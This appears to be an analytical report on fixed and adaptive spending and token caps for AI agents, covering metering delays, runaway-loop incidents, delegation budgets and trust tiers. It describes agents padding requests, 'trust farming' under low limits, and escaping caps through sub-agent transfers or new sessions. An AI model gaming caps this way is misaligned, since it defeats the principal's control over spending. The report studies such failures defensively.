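# Fixed and adaptive resource caps for AI agents

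## Resource caps and the ways they can move

A resource cap is a limit on how much an AI agent may spend or use before something outside the agent stops it. The agent might be buying office supplies on a company card, or working on a long programming job that costs money for every word the underlying model reads and writes. Someone has to set the cap and decide whether it can change while the agent is working. Some owners keep the cap fixed. Others let it rise when the agent is busy, when the job looks large, or when the agent has behaved well for a while.

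### Agents and what they consume

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to pursue a goal, choosing its own steps as it runs. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) divides an agent into a goal, a component that decides at run time what to do next, a persistent memory, and an interface to the outside world. Because an agent's resource use depends on the steps it chooses, it is usually harder to predict than that of an ordinary program, which follows instructions written beforehand.

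Foster also separates what an agent can do from what it has the authority to do, and traces that authority to a principal. Here, the *principal* is the person or organisation that owns the resources and sets the agent's cap. An agent with a working card number can pay any shop that takes the card, but the principal may have authorised only a few shops and a limited amount of spending.

Money is the most familiar resource. Ramp, Mercury, Corpay and Sunrate now offer corporate cards that agents can use to pay vendors, book travel and buy supplies within spending limits, according to PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* (2026). Agents also use tokens (the fragments of text by which model providers measure usage), computing time and calls to outside services. An owner can cap several resources at once. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives example caps of 100,000 tokens, 50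 service calls, 10 rounds of work and $5 in outside costs, and the agent has to stop when it reaches any one of them. *ASPIRE* (2026), a platform where an agent looks for equations that describe a system, limits each round of work by default to 60 model responses, an hour of running time and $10.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides resource budgets into internal ones, which the agent's own computation uses up, and external ones, which its actions use up. A purchasing agent has both, because it uses tokens to compare prices and dollars to buy goods.

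Many agents can also start sub-agents, which are further copies of a model that take on part of the job. If each sub-agent received a fresh allowance, an agent could raise its own cap by delegating. *Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, prevents this by taking the sub-agent's allowance out of its parent's. The cap then holds only if these transfers are recorded correctly. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance through a transfer, but the next version fixed the bug.

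### What a cap does, and what it leaves at risk

In this report, a limit is a cap only if it stops something. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a hard spend limit, which is a cap because it makes further requests fail, and a spend alert, which is not a cap because it sends a notification while traffic continues. The agent cards from the fintech company Mercury also have caps. Mercury's *Agent cards* explains that a human creates the card and sets a daily, weekly or monthly limit, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* notes that the agent cannot raise that limit.

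An agent's *exposure* is the most that can be lost before someone outside the agent can stop it, and it can exceed the cap for two reasons. One is slow metering. Ye and Tan point out that the token count of a model call becomes known only when the call ends, so a single large call can run past the limit. The data company Snowflake checks agents' spending against their budgets periodically, according to its *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents*, so agents can overspend between checks. The other reason is inattention. If nobody looks at the account for a quarter, a $1,000 monthly cap carries an exposure of $3,000, because the cap refills each month.

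### The cap as a rule

Write $c_t$ for the cap in period $t$ and $s_t$ for whatever signal the cap responds to in that period. Next period's cap is then a function of the two:

$$c_{t+1} = f(c_t, s_t)$$

The period may be a month, a single task, or the interval between two requests. A *fixed cap* is a ceiling that nothing the agent does or reports can raise. In the formula, $f(c_t, s_t) = c_t$ whatever the signal. An *adaptive cap* is a ceiling that a stated rule raises or lowers in response to a signal about the agent or its work. *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction between "bounded" agents and "governable adaptive" ones, whose bounds move under explicit rules. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a strict version of the fixed cap. The surrounding infrastructure tracks six ceilings, including computing cost, irreversible effects and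 depth of delegation. The agent cannot negotiate them, and they can only shrink as agents delegate work to sub-agents.

A fixed cap can be changed. Card controls are easy to edit, and Stripe's *Issuing for agents* suggests tightening them when a task changes scope, loosening them when someone approves more budget, and removing them for trusted agents with broad mandates. The cap is still fixed if the agent's behavior didn't cause the change, as when a finance director doubles the limit because the company has doubled its staff. But if she raises it every time the agent runs out, the company has an adaptive cap in practice, with a person making the adjustments instead of a formula.

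The rule also changes how much the agent can spend unchecked. Suppose it adds 20% to the cap after every month in which the agent reaches its limit, and that again nobody looks for a quarter. The agent can spend $1,000 in the first month, $1,200 in the second and $1,440 in the third, for a total of $3,640. The principal who approved the $1,000 cap also approved these increases, perhaps without calculating the total.

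### Four signals, and who produces them

The simplest signal for adjusting a cap is how much of it the agent uses. Google Cloud's *Quota adjuster* describes a cloud computing system that works this way. When peak use comes close to the quota, the system tries to raise the quota, typically by 10–20%. It never tries to lower a quota, and it does not change any quota on which the customer has placed a manual cap. A meter outside the agent measures use, so the agent cannot misreport it, but the agent can still raise the reading by consuming more.

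OpenAI's limits on a customer's account rise with the customer's total purchases of credit, which are closely related to use. The limits rise in *tiers*, a few levels of trust that each have their own limits or permissions. An account that has bought $100 of credit may use up to $5,000 a month, and one that has bought $500 may use up to $200,000. The customer buys the credit, but an agent that uses it quickly gives the customer a reason to buy more.

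**Explicit requests.** The agent can also just ask. It writes this signal itself, so its influence is complete unless the rule attaches a condition or a price. Anthropic attaches a condition for its customers, who can request higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?*. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) attaches a price. In that design, extra permissions draw down a budget that refills over time, and repeated requests multiply the cost by

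$$h = 1 + \lambda \sum_j 2^{-(t-t_j)/T}$$

where the $t_j$ are the times of earlier requests, including refused ones, $\lambda$ sets the size of the surcharge and $T$ is its half-life. With $\lambda = 1$, a third request straight after two others costs three times the base price, and after a wait of one half-life it costs twice the base price. When a request stays within the outer bounds but the budget cannot support it, the decision goes to the owner.

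**Estimated task size.** A cap can be based on a forecast of what the task will need, and it matters who makes that forecast. The working agent may make it, as Lin and colleagues propose, by predicting at every step an upper and a lower bound on what it still needs. In *AgentCollab* (2026), a larger model steps in when a smaller one gets stuck, and the larger model's allowance grows with the number of consecutive failures reported by the system's self-evaluation, up to a maximum. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses a separate allocation agent to estimate how much each phase of the work would gain from more money and then divide a fixed total. The principal could also make the forecast, using order books or past projects. The working agent's influence shrinks across these arrangements, but it keeps some if a separate estimator relies on its description of the task.

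A cap that responds to use, requests or estimated task size is a *demand-tied cap*.

**Conduct.** A *record-tied cap* depends on the agent's past conduct, usually summarized in a trust score that rises after good outcomes and falls after bad ones. Normally someone or something other than the agent does the grading. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do as they run, the host computer and the gate that checks each action supply the grades. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) recommends basing spending authority on each model's measured performance, so the signal comes from an outside test. In the payment scheme of *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), evidence from audits helps set future limits.

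The agent can improve its record by behaving well, as intended. But a reliable agent and one that is *trust farming* can both have a clean record. Trust farming means behaving well under low limits in order to reach a higher limit and abuse it.

Real caps often combine these signals. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company assigns customers to tiers by both usage history and account standing. A customer can also set its own limit below the tier's, and the lower limit applies.

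### Two errors and a purchasing agent

Suppose a company gives an agent a card for buying supplies, with a cap of $1,000 a month. The true need, meaning what the company's work requires, is $600. In an ordinary month, nothing goes wrong and $400 of the cap is unused.

The company can set the cap too low or too high. A cap that is too low stops useful work. With a cap of $500, the last $100 of necessary orders would not go through. The damage can be larger than the shortfall, because work that stops halfway may be worth nothing. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, observe that usage limits waste the tokens already spent on whatever the agent leaves unfinished. A cap that is too high exposes the company to larger losses. The idle $400 costs nothing as long as the agent buys only what the company needs, but the company could lose it if the agent malfunctions, falls for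 a scam or runs up a runaway bill. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, describes a similar pair of errors, under-delegation and over-delegation, in handing work to agents generally.

A cap that is too low is easier to notice than one that is too high. If a low cap leaves the printer without toner, staff notice within days, but nobody notices excess headroom until something uses it. A principal who adjusts caps in response to complaints will therefore tend to raise them.

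Suppose the agent places orders for $1,400 in a busy month. The rules in the table are invented, but each is typical of its kind.

| Kind of cap | Rule | In the busy month | Cap the month after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $1,000, whatever happens | $1,000 goes through, $400 waits | $1,000 |
| Demand-tied (use) | Rises 20% after a month at the limit | $1,000 goes through, $400 waits | $1,200 |
| Demand-tied (request) | Grants up to 50% extra for the month on request | All $1,400 goes through | $1,000 |
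| Demand-tied (task size) | Equals the forecast for the month | All $1,400 goes through if the forecast was $1,400 | The next forecast, normally $600 |
| Record-tied | $2,000 after six clean months, $1,000 before | All $1,400 after six clean months, otherwise $1,000 | $2,000 or $1,000, depending on the record |
| Flexible share of a fixed total | Three agents share $3,000 | All $1,400 goes through if the other two need no more than $1,600 | Whatever the others leave; the total stays at $3,000 |

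This table could describe two different months. In one, the company has hired new staff and needs $1,400 of supplies, so the fixed cap holds up $400 of useful purchases. In the other, the company still needs only $600, and the remaining $800 is *padding*, meaning use or requests beyond what the task requires, whether deliberate, learned or careless. The fixed cap then lets through $400 of padding, and the request rule lets through all $800.

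The *apparent need*, meaning need as the cap-setting rule measures it, is $1,400 in both months, so the rules for use and for requests give the same result in each. A forecast could differ between the months if it came from someone who knew the staffing plan and did not rely on the agent. A record-tied cap could also change, but only later, and only if a reviewer recognised the padding and marked the agent down for it.

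### Where the positions part

People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about which row to choose. Some would keep the cap fixed, some would adjust it to demand or task size, some would raise it for agents with a good record, and others would fix the total but let the shares within it change. Much of the disagreement is about three questions of fact.

1. Can need be faked? If an agent can produce apparent need cheaply, a demand-tied cap rises for padding as readily as for work.
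2. Does a higher limit create its own demand? The purchasing agent needs $600 under a cap of $1,000. If it would find uses for $900 under a cap of $2,000, then raising the cap changes the very quantity that the cap is supposed to follow, and even an honest agent could ratchet its own limit upwards.
3. Does good conduct under a low cap predict conduct under a high one? Record-tied caps rest on the assumption that it does. Six clean months at $1,000 show how the agent behaves with $1,000, and the company wants to know how it will behave with $2,000.

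## The case for a fixed ceiling

A principal with a fixed cap mostly doesn't need to answer these questions, because the answers wouldn't change the cap. Supporters see this as the main strength of fixed caps, since the cap still holds if the principal has misjudged the agent.

### A loss known in advance

The principal can work out the worst case on the day she sets the cap. If the cap is $c$ a month, $n$ months pass before anyone looks, and slow metering lets at most $m$ slip past the limit each month, the loss is at most

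$$L = n(c + m)$$

For the purchasing agent with $1,000 a month, a year without review can cost $12,000 plus the overshoot. Under the rule that adds 20% after every month at the limit, the same year can cost about $39,600, and by the last month the cap is above $7,400. The principal can calculate that figure too, if she thinks to. She can't do this for a cap that follows forecasts or trust scores, because those for the coming year don't exist yet. To limit the year's cost, she would have to add a maximum to the rule, which would itself be a fixed cap.

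A fixed cap is also easy to check. Before each purchase, the system adds the price to what the agent has already spent and compares the total with the cap. An auditor can repeat the comparison from the receipts. To audit a cap tied to the agent's record, she would also have to check the grades, the evidence behind them and the formula that sets the limit from them.

A fixed cap doesn't change in response to any signal, so the agent can't increase its future budget by padding its orders or by behaving unusually well while its limit is low. This is true whether the agent plans ahead or has learned in training that some behavior leads to more resources. The agent can still waste the budget it has.

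### Hard caps by default

Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set monthly amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. He says agents make it very easy to set up programs that call paid services or rent storage and computing power, so more people can run up unexpected bills. A warning email isn't enough, because the customer may be asleep when it arrives.

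Some agents spend too fast for a warning to help. Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. An agent reconciling a financial company's accounts came across a corrupted record and repeatedly tried to fix it. In under an hour, it made more than 15,000 paid calls at a cost of about $50,000.

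One objection to a fixed ceiling is that businesses don't want their applications to fail because of a budget. Willison expects that most businesses and individuals would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but this is a guess and could easily be wrong for a hospital or a payment system. Under his proposal, a customer could tick a box to remove the cap and accept responsibility for the charges. The default still matters because a beginner who deploys an agent's code is unlikely to look for a safety setting.

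Two large cloud companies added spending caps in 2026, Willison reports. In July, Google Cloud launched Spend Caps, which let a customer set a monthly cap on particular services within a project. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, followed on September 16 with a monthly limit for a whole project, and it pauses any project that reaches the limit. The AWS feature is available only to a limited number of customers so far, according to AWS's *Create a spend limit in Amazon Settings*.

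AWS can also act before a project reaches its limit. About seven days before the forecast date, it stops the project from launching new resources, and about five days before, it pauses idle ones while active applications keep running. This partly addresses the worry about sudden failures, but it works only if spending rises slowly enough to forecast. If an agent uses up the month's budget in an hour, there is no time for these earlier steps, and only the final stop protects the owner.

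For agents, AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends separate limits for each reasoning cycle, each task and each day. A system outside the agent's control loop should check them before every call, so that a manipulated agent can't get around them. If the company adds a $100 daily limit to its $1,000 monthly one, a single bad night can cost at most $100. Some model providers also offer layered limits. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) describes how an Anthropic customer can set a monthly cap for the whole organisation and put limits on individual workspaces beneath it.

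All of this depends on the meter keeping up with spending. *[WARNING] Deep Research Max stuck in 92h loop, spend cap failed*, a post on Google's developer forum, reports that a spend cap in Google's AI Studio acted after four days instead of ten minutes. This is one customer's complaint about a sum of only about €26, but a delay that long could make $m$ the largest term in the formula.

### Passing a ceiling down the chain

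A cap on spending doesn't stop an agent from doing serious damage with an action that costs little, such as deleting a customer database. *Bounded Agents* describes six ceilings that the system fixes at the start of a session, and only one of them covers computing cost. The others limit the depth of delegation, irreversible effects, the total damage the agents could do (the "blast radius"), the sensitivity of the data, and the combining of actions across domains.

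The blast radius shows how the ceilings shrink. Whoever deploys the system gives each resource $r$ a rating from 0 to 1 for the damage it could contribute. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is within its permitted scope and the rating fits within what remains of its budget:

$$\text{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max} - \beta_{\text{consumed}}$$

When an agent delegates, the sub-agent's ceiling $\beta_{\max}$ can be no higher than its parent's, and the sub-agent inherits everything the parent has already consumed. Suppose the parent has a ceiling of 0.8 and has consumed 0.3, so it can still reach resources rated up to 0.5. A sub-agent with a ceiling of 0.6 also starts with 0.3 consumed, so it can reach only resources rated up to 0.3. The permitted scope can also only narrow, so each agent in the chain can reach at most what the agent above it could reach. *Bounded Agents* proves this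 by induction along the chain. A principal who knows what the first agent could damage therefore has an upper limit on what each agent below it could damage.

The implementation gave the expected answer in all 99 test chains, which were two to eight steps long, allowing 23 requests and refusing 76. The design has one important documented gap. Its ceilings apply to each session separately, so an attack split across several sessions gets through. An agent that can open new sessions could renew its computing budget in the same way. The principal therefore needs another cap above the sessions, for example on the account that pays for them.

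Ye and Tan state a related rule for resources that agents use up, such as tokens and money. If $u_j^{(r)}$ is the amount of resource $r$ that agent $j$ uses and $B^{(r)}$ is the total budget for it, then

$$\sum_j u_j^{(r)} \le B^{(r)} \quad \text{for every resource } r$$

Under a rule called conservation, an agent with 100,000 tokens that gives 60,000 to its sub-agents has 40,000 left, however many sub-agents it creates. The rule fixes the total but lets the shares change.

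Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by a chain of three agents. The shares the system handed out never added up to more than the total, but slow metering let one agent use 56,000 tokens against its limit of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it.

In another experiment, agents attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, and once with no token limit and up to six rounds. With the token limit, agents used 90% fewer tokens on average (3,461 against 34,606), and the variance was 525 times lower. They solved 52.9% of the problems, against 60.0% without the limit. That difference was not statistically significant, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

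Most of the saving probably came from giving the limited agents fewer rounds and regular updates on their remaining budget, rather than from the token cap. The average limited run used only about 7% of its 50,000 tokens, so runs rarely reached the cap. A cap would matter mainly in the rare runaway runs, which also cause most of the variance.

### The $47,000 loop

Ye and Tan open their paper with a now widely circulated story about a team that deployed four research agents. Two of the agents got stuck asking each other for clarification, and eleven days later the team had a bill for $47,000. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls it a "real documented incident".

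The story comes from one company, which ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) identifies as GetOnStack. The company reported its own loss while promoting a platform meant to prevent such losses. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story from a Medium post to the news site Tech Startups, which picked it up in November 2025. Ye and Tan cite the Tech Startups version. Anhaia points out that this version gives each of the four agents a role, which the Medium post does not. Anhaia also insists that the figure is real, but offers no invoice or other evidence.

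The figures don't add up either. ZenML and Anhaia both give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which come to $25,658. Neither account explains the remaining $21,342 of the $47,000 total. *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, Data Party THU's condensed repost of the first-person account, gives the same costs for the first and last weeks and the same total. The length of the loop doesn't explain the gap, since the last two weeks together cost only $24,640.

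A loop of this kind is entirely plausible, but the only support for the $47,000 figure is a claim by a company with something to sell. The case for a fixed cap doesn't depend on that figure. Based on the published weekly amounts, a cap of $500 a week would have limited spending over the four weeks to $1,627, even if nobody had checked the account.

### Sixty-three overruns

Khan (2026) provides better evidence in *Token Budgets*. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects for terms such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop", and kept 110 of the 167 candidates found. Of those 110, 63 were confirmed overruns that users had reported. Most of the rest were missing features that maintainers acknowledged or users requested. Khan chose projects partly because they showed signs of budget trouble, and the sample excludes closed commercial products, so the catalogue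 shows that overruns recur in many independent projects but not how common they are.

Khan sorted all 110 entries by cause. The largest group, with 27, was retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a failing step. Another 22 involved costs that the software didn't show properly. In 12 cases the framework had no adequate spending cap, and 11 came from delegation to sub-agents. The remaining 38 involved growing inputs, storage or images, or settings that the software dropped without warning. These counts are rough because a second rater agreed only moderately with Khan about the causes, though they agreed much more closely on which entries were real incidents.

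Khan argues that a hard cap enforced while the program runs limits the cost of all eight kinds of failure, which would in principle cover all 63 incidents. The cap would not fix the underlying bugs, and the amount it saves depends on its level. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days. A monthly cap of $1,000 would have cut the first loss by about half if it all fell in one month, but would not have reduced the second.

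Khan also tested how well different controls hold a cap, using a copy of one of the retry loops and a limit of about half a cent. Step limits did badly, and in the worst case the agent spent more than ten times the cap. Tools that added up spending after each call let one call too many through. Khan's own software sets aside a cautious estimate of each call's cost beforehand, refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the remaining budget, and returns the difference afterwards. It never exceeded the cap in these tests. However, the default estimate is four to six times the true cost, so an agent may have to stop with money left. The method also isn't reliable for models whose providers bill for hidden reasoning, because the limit on output length doesn't cover that reasoning.

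A fixed cap is a simple rule, but sub-agents make it harder to enforce correctly. If several sub-agents check a shared balance before any has spent from it, every check can succeed and the total can still exceed the cap. In Khan's test, a careless version of the check overspent in all 30 runs, while a version that locked the balance during each check never did.

### When people raise the cap

Critics object that fixed caps don't stay fixed, because when an agent reaches its limit and customers are waiting, someone raises it. Cloud services make this easy. AWS recommends a new limit based on current spending, and raising the limit reactivates a paused project. AWS also lets the owner remove the limit at any time. A cap that people raise in this way is in practice a demand-tied cap, and on AWS the agent's own spending helps determine the new limit.

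Defenders can reply that the cap still worked on Friday, because it stopped the spending until a person made a decision and so limited the exposure to the old limit plus the overshoot. By contrast, Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, gave one of his agents a wallet that had no such stop. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent cost him $1,000 in a weekend. Churchill (2026) points out in *The token wallet that refilled itself* that the wallet charged his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out. Reaching the number in the settings stopped nothing, so the agent could have gone on spending for as long as the card worked.

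This reply holds only if the person looks into the request. If a finance director approves every increase within a minute, the approval step adds a short delay but very little protection.

Informal raises have some clear disadvantages compared with a written adaptive rule. They have no maximum, so nobody can calculate the worst case. People make them when work has stopped and the pressure is greatest, and rarely lower the cap afterward. Four increases of 50% in a year would take the purchasing agent from $1,000 a month to more than $5,000. A written rule that adds 20% at a time and stops at $2,000 a month limits spending to $24,000 a year plus the overshoot, and the company can test it on past spending before adopting it.

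A written rule for raising a cap operates even when nobody is awake, and an agent can learn what triggers it, whereas a person can ask what the money is for and refuse. An informal raise is therefore probably better than an automatic one if someone really investigates first. But the pressure to raise a cap also discourages people from investigating, so informal raises will usually be worse. This is a judgment about incentives, and measurements of how often people investigate could overturn it.

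A company can leave the decision to raise the cap with a person and still set written rules for it. The rules can name who may raise the cap and how far, require evidence that doesn't come from the agent, and give every increase an end date. The cap then returns to $1,000 automatically, and anyone who wants to keep the higher limit has to justify it when the work is running normally. The web hosting company Vercel also separates raising the limit from restarting paused projects, which AWS combines, so the owner has to resume each project by hand.

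## The case for caps that follow demand or task size

A fixed cap limits how much an agent can waste, but if the agent hits the cap just before it finishes, everything it used is wasted. If the principal then tries again under the same cap, the task can use more resources under a tight cap than under a loose one. Supporters of caps tied to demand start from this problem.

### What a tight cap costs

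*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (Li, Gunawardena and Li, 2026) measured how a token cap affects agents that build simulations of power converters, the circuits that change electricity from one form or voltage to another. In the construction tasks, an agent received a written specification and an empty template and had to produce a working simulation, which an independent script then checked. The researchers ran most of these tests with Flash-Next, a model on a small device in their laboratory, and capped the number of tokens it could write in each run.

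Flash-Next passed 1 of 48 runs with a cap of 115,000 tokens and 32 of 62 with a cap of 230,000. In 26 of the runs under the lower cap, it used up its tokens before writing anything and submitted the empty template. A larger model running on two devices did no better than Flash-Next under the lower cap but passed 9 of 10 runs under the higher one.

The lower cap didn't save anything either. Let $p$ be the share of runs that pass, and let $C_{\text{pass}}$ and $C_{\text{fail}}$ be the average costs of a passing and a failing run. A principal who repeats the task until it succeeds should expect to pay

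$$C_{\text{success}} = C_{\text{pass}} + \frac{1-p}{p}\,C_{\text{fail}}$$

At $p = 1/48$, there are 47 failures for every success. Li and colleagues counted about 5.4 million output tokens per solved task under the lower cap and 0.4 million under the higher one, a more than 13-fold difference. Each solved task also took about 70 hours of running time under the lower cap, compared with five under the higher one. The formula assumes that somebody recognises each failure, since a principal who accepted the empty template would use fewer tokens but have no solution.

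In Ye and Tan's experiment, by contrast, agents with a token limit solved nearly as many programming problems as agents without one, but they used only about 7% of their limit on average. A cap does little harm while it is well above what the agent needs, but a lot once it falls below that level. Li and colleagues suggest looking for that level by running a few trials at two budgets.

The case for an adaptive cap also requires tasks to differ so much that no single number suits them all. Otherwise, the principal could simply replace the 115,000-token cap with a fixed cap of 230,000. The tasks in this study did differ that much. A typical repair of an existing model used 63 kilojoules of energy, and a typical construction run under the higher cap used 354. A repair run that got stuck and used all 230,000 tokens would consume about 400 kilojoules, more than six times the usual amount for a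 repair.

The number of tokens a task needs also depends on the model. A cloud model, gpt-6.1-sol, passed all 12 of its construction runs under the 115,000-token cap and used between 12% and 49% of it. A forecast of task size therefore applies to one task and one model, and it goes out of date when the principal switches models.

A larger budget doesn't make every run succeed. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) gave agents millions of items to process, such as product listings, and far too few tokens to run a large model on each one. Each agent had to build something that used fewer tokens, such as a program or a small trained model. It had ten hours and 5 million tokens, with some kinds of token weighted more than others. Of 60 runs, 21 hit the token limit, and eight of those hadn't delivered the required file.

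The researchers repeated all 21 runs, still stating the limit but no longer enforcing it. Some scores rose a lot. In detecting AI-written text, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.713 to 0.929 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 0.500 to 0.800. Sol's score for extracting product details doubled, from 0.184 to 0.386. But in judging whether a product matched a shopper's search, Sol gained only 0.074 and still reached about half the score it gets by answering each item directly. Of the 60 runs, 48 had originally scored clearly below what the same model gets by answering directly, and 47 still did. Each average covers two runs and the repeats were fresh attempts, so luck may explain some of the changes.

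The other 39 runs had stopped on their own, sometimes with very poor work. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite once read a shortened preview of the input, mistook its 49 rows for the whole job and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a higher cap would not have helped. Sol hit the limit both on the task where extra tokens doubled its score and on the one where they barely helped, so a rule that raises the cap in response to use would have given it more tokens on both.

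### Grants sized by a frozen forecast

The principal can decide beforehand how much each piece of work should need and grant that amount once, instead of reacting to use. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built such a system to defend against attackers who try to run up an agent's bill, for example by planting huge texts in the data it reads. Every model or tool call passes through a trusted program called the Host, which holds the budget.

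The Host begins with a fixed plan that divides the job into subtasks. The agent may change how it works within a subtask, but it can't add a subtask with a budget.

The forecast comes from earlier runs without attacks. Suppose call $j$ in a subtask cost $c_j$ tokens, and the Host had to reserve up to $q_j$ tokens before allowing it. The credit that the subtask needed is then

$$Y = \max\Big\{\sum_j c_j,\ \max_j\Big(\sum_{\ell<j} c_\ell + q_j\Big)\Big\}$$

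The first term is what the subtask spent. The second is the most it had to have available at any moment, counting the full reservation for the next call. Chen and colleagues take the figure for the most demanding subtask in each past task and use a set quantile of these figures as a baseline. They then correct the baseline using the errors of similar forecasts on tasks left out of the fitting. The result, $\hat{Y}$, is a single number for each combination of model and type of business, such as airline bookings. They fix it before the agent starts work.

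When a subtask becomes ready, the Host compares the forecast with $q_1$, the most that the first call could cost. It takes the larger of the two and adds a safety margin $\epsilon$:

$$B = (1+\epsilon)\max\{\hat{Y},\, q_1\}$$

In a hypothetical case with a forecast of 40,000 tokens, a first call of at most 12,000 and a margin of 10%, the grant is 44,000 tokens. If the first call could use 60,000, the grant is 66,000. If the grant would exceed the subtask's own maximum or what is left of the total, the Host suspends the work instead of granting part of the amount.

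Each subtask gets one grant of tokens. An agent that retries, restarts, makes a new plan or takes a new name gets no extra tokens, because the Host records the grant against the subtask in the original plan. Unused tokens go back to the common pool. An agent that runs out or gets stuck can continue only by drawing on a recovery reserve, a fixed share of the total that the Host sets aside at the start. The reserve never refills, and all the subtasks share it, along with a limited number of recovery attempts.

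Chen and colleagues tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks against an agent that had the same plan but no token budgets. Without attacks, the budgets did little harm. With the model Qwen3.8-Flash, both agents completed 76% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the agent with budgets completed 86% and the agent without them completed 83%.

The results were less consistent under attack. When an attacker inflated one tool result to 512 kilobytes, the Qwen agent with budgets used 77% fewer tokens and completed slightly fewer tasks. When an attacker planted four large texts in a single task, budgets cut token use by 22.5% but also reduced task completion from 57% to 43%. Depending on the attack, agents with budgets completed 55% to 64% of tasks with the recovery reserve and 21% to 31% without it. Evidently, a forecast from normal runs was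 often too small once something went wrong.

These tests don't show that forecast-sized grants beat a single fixed cap, since the comparison agent had no token cap. The system also restricts the size of tool results and drops old messages between subtasks, which probably explains part of the saving. Because the total for the whole run is fixed, the principal can still work out the worst case in advance.

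An agent has almost no influence on its grant during a run. It could have some over the longer term, because the forecast is based on what agents used on past tasks, which may be more than those tasks required. If earlier runs were wasteful, the forecast includes that waste, and refitting it on newer runs would add any padding that has appeared since.

### A budget that refills

A forecast can also fail because the job turns out differently than expected. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* describes a design that lets the agent request more permissions as it works and deducts each request from a budget. The budget covers permissions, such as the right to read or change a code repository, rather than tokens or money, but the same arithmetic could apply to spending.

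The budget $b$ has a maximum size and refills at a steady rate $r$. Each extra permission $g$ costs something for every minute the agent holds it. That price is a base weight $w_g$ (1 for reading and 3 for writing, in the paper's example) multiplied by the surcharge for repeated requests $h_g$ and by a factor $s$, which grows as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of permissions. While the budget is neither full nor empty, it changes at the rate

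$$\frac{db}{dt} = r - s\sum_g h_g w_g$$

If the budget reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra permissions. The system accepts a new request only if the budget could support, for a set time (ten minutes in the example), everything the agent would then hold. Otherwise the request goes to the owner.

For the surcharge, the example sets $\lambda = 0.25$ and a half-life of 30 minutes. If an agent with no earlier requests asks once a minute, the multiple for its $k$-th request is

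$$h_k = 1 + 0.25\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} 2^{-i/30}$$

| Request in the burst | Multiple of the base price |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 1.24 |
| 3rd | 1.48 |
| 5th | 1.94 |
| 8th | 2.60 |
| 10th | 3.01 |

The ten requests together cost about twice as much as ten widely spaced ones of the same kind. The next request costs 2.13 times the base price if the agent first waits 30 minutes, or 1.14 times if it waits two hours.

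The surcharge works against looping and hijacked agents, which tend to make requests in bursts. It has little effect on an agent that makes one request an hour indefinitely, which incurs only about 8% extra. An agent doing legitimate work that keeps retrying because a service is down incurs the full surcharge, because refused requests count too.

The refill rate limits the patient agent. With the example's maximum of 600 units and refill of 5 a minute, it can spend at most $600 + 5 \times 1{,}440 = 7{,}800$ units in a day unless the owner adds more. The agent can choose when to spend, but its average spending over a long period can't exceed the refill rate.

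For the purchasing agent, a similar rule might keep the $1,000 monthly cap and add a reserve of $400 that refills by $100 a month. The reserve would cover the extra $400 in the busy month of $1,400. If the next month were just as busy, the reserve would hold only $100, and the company would have to approve the other $300. Without approval, the agent could spend at most $13,500 in a year, compared with $12,000 under the plain cap.

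A second busy month may mean that the company has grown, and the design allows for lasting changes. If the agent needs the same extra permission in enough of its recent tasks, the system proposes that the owner make it permanent. The system also proposes removing permissions that the agent no longer uses, whereas Google Cloud's quota adjuster never tries to lower a quota.

Nobody has tested how agents respond to these prices. The paper offers only a short simulation with parameters chosen for illustration. In it, a hijacked agent asks for one private repository a minute, obtains eight and can't afford the ninth. The price limits how much private code the agent can read, but a separate ban on combining certain permissions stops it from publishing any.

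### Limits that rise with money paid

Model providers estimate demand more crudely, from how much the customer has already paid. On OpenAI's tiers, going from $100 to $500 in total purchases raises the monthly limit by $195,000. Total purchases can't fall, so this measure gives no basis for lowering the limit when the customer has less work.

Payment can be an unreliable sign of demand, even though it seems hard to fake, because the agent's use runs down the principal's money. If the account's wallet refills automatically, like the one Branden Jenkins gave his agent, the agent could move the account into a higher tier without anyone deciding that the work had grown. A company that wants its agent to spend $1,000 a month needs a lower cap of its own, because even the $5,000 ceiling that comes with $100 of purchases is too high to protect it.

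### Autopilot

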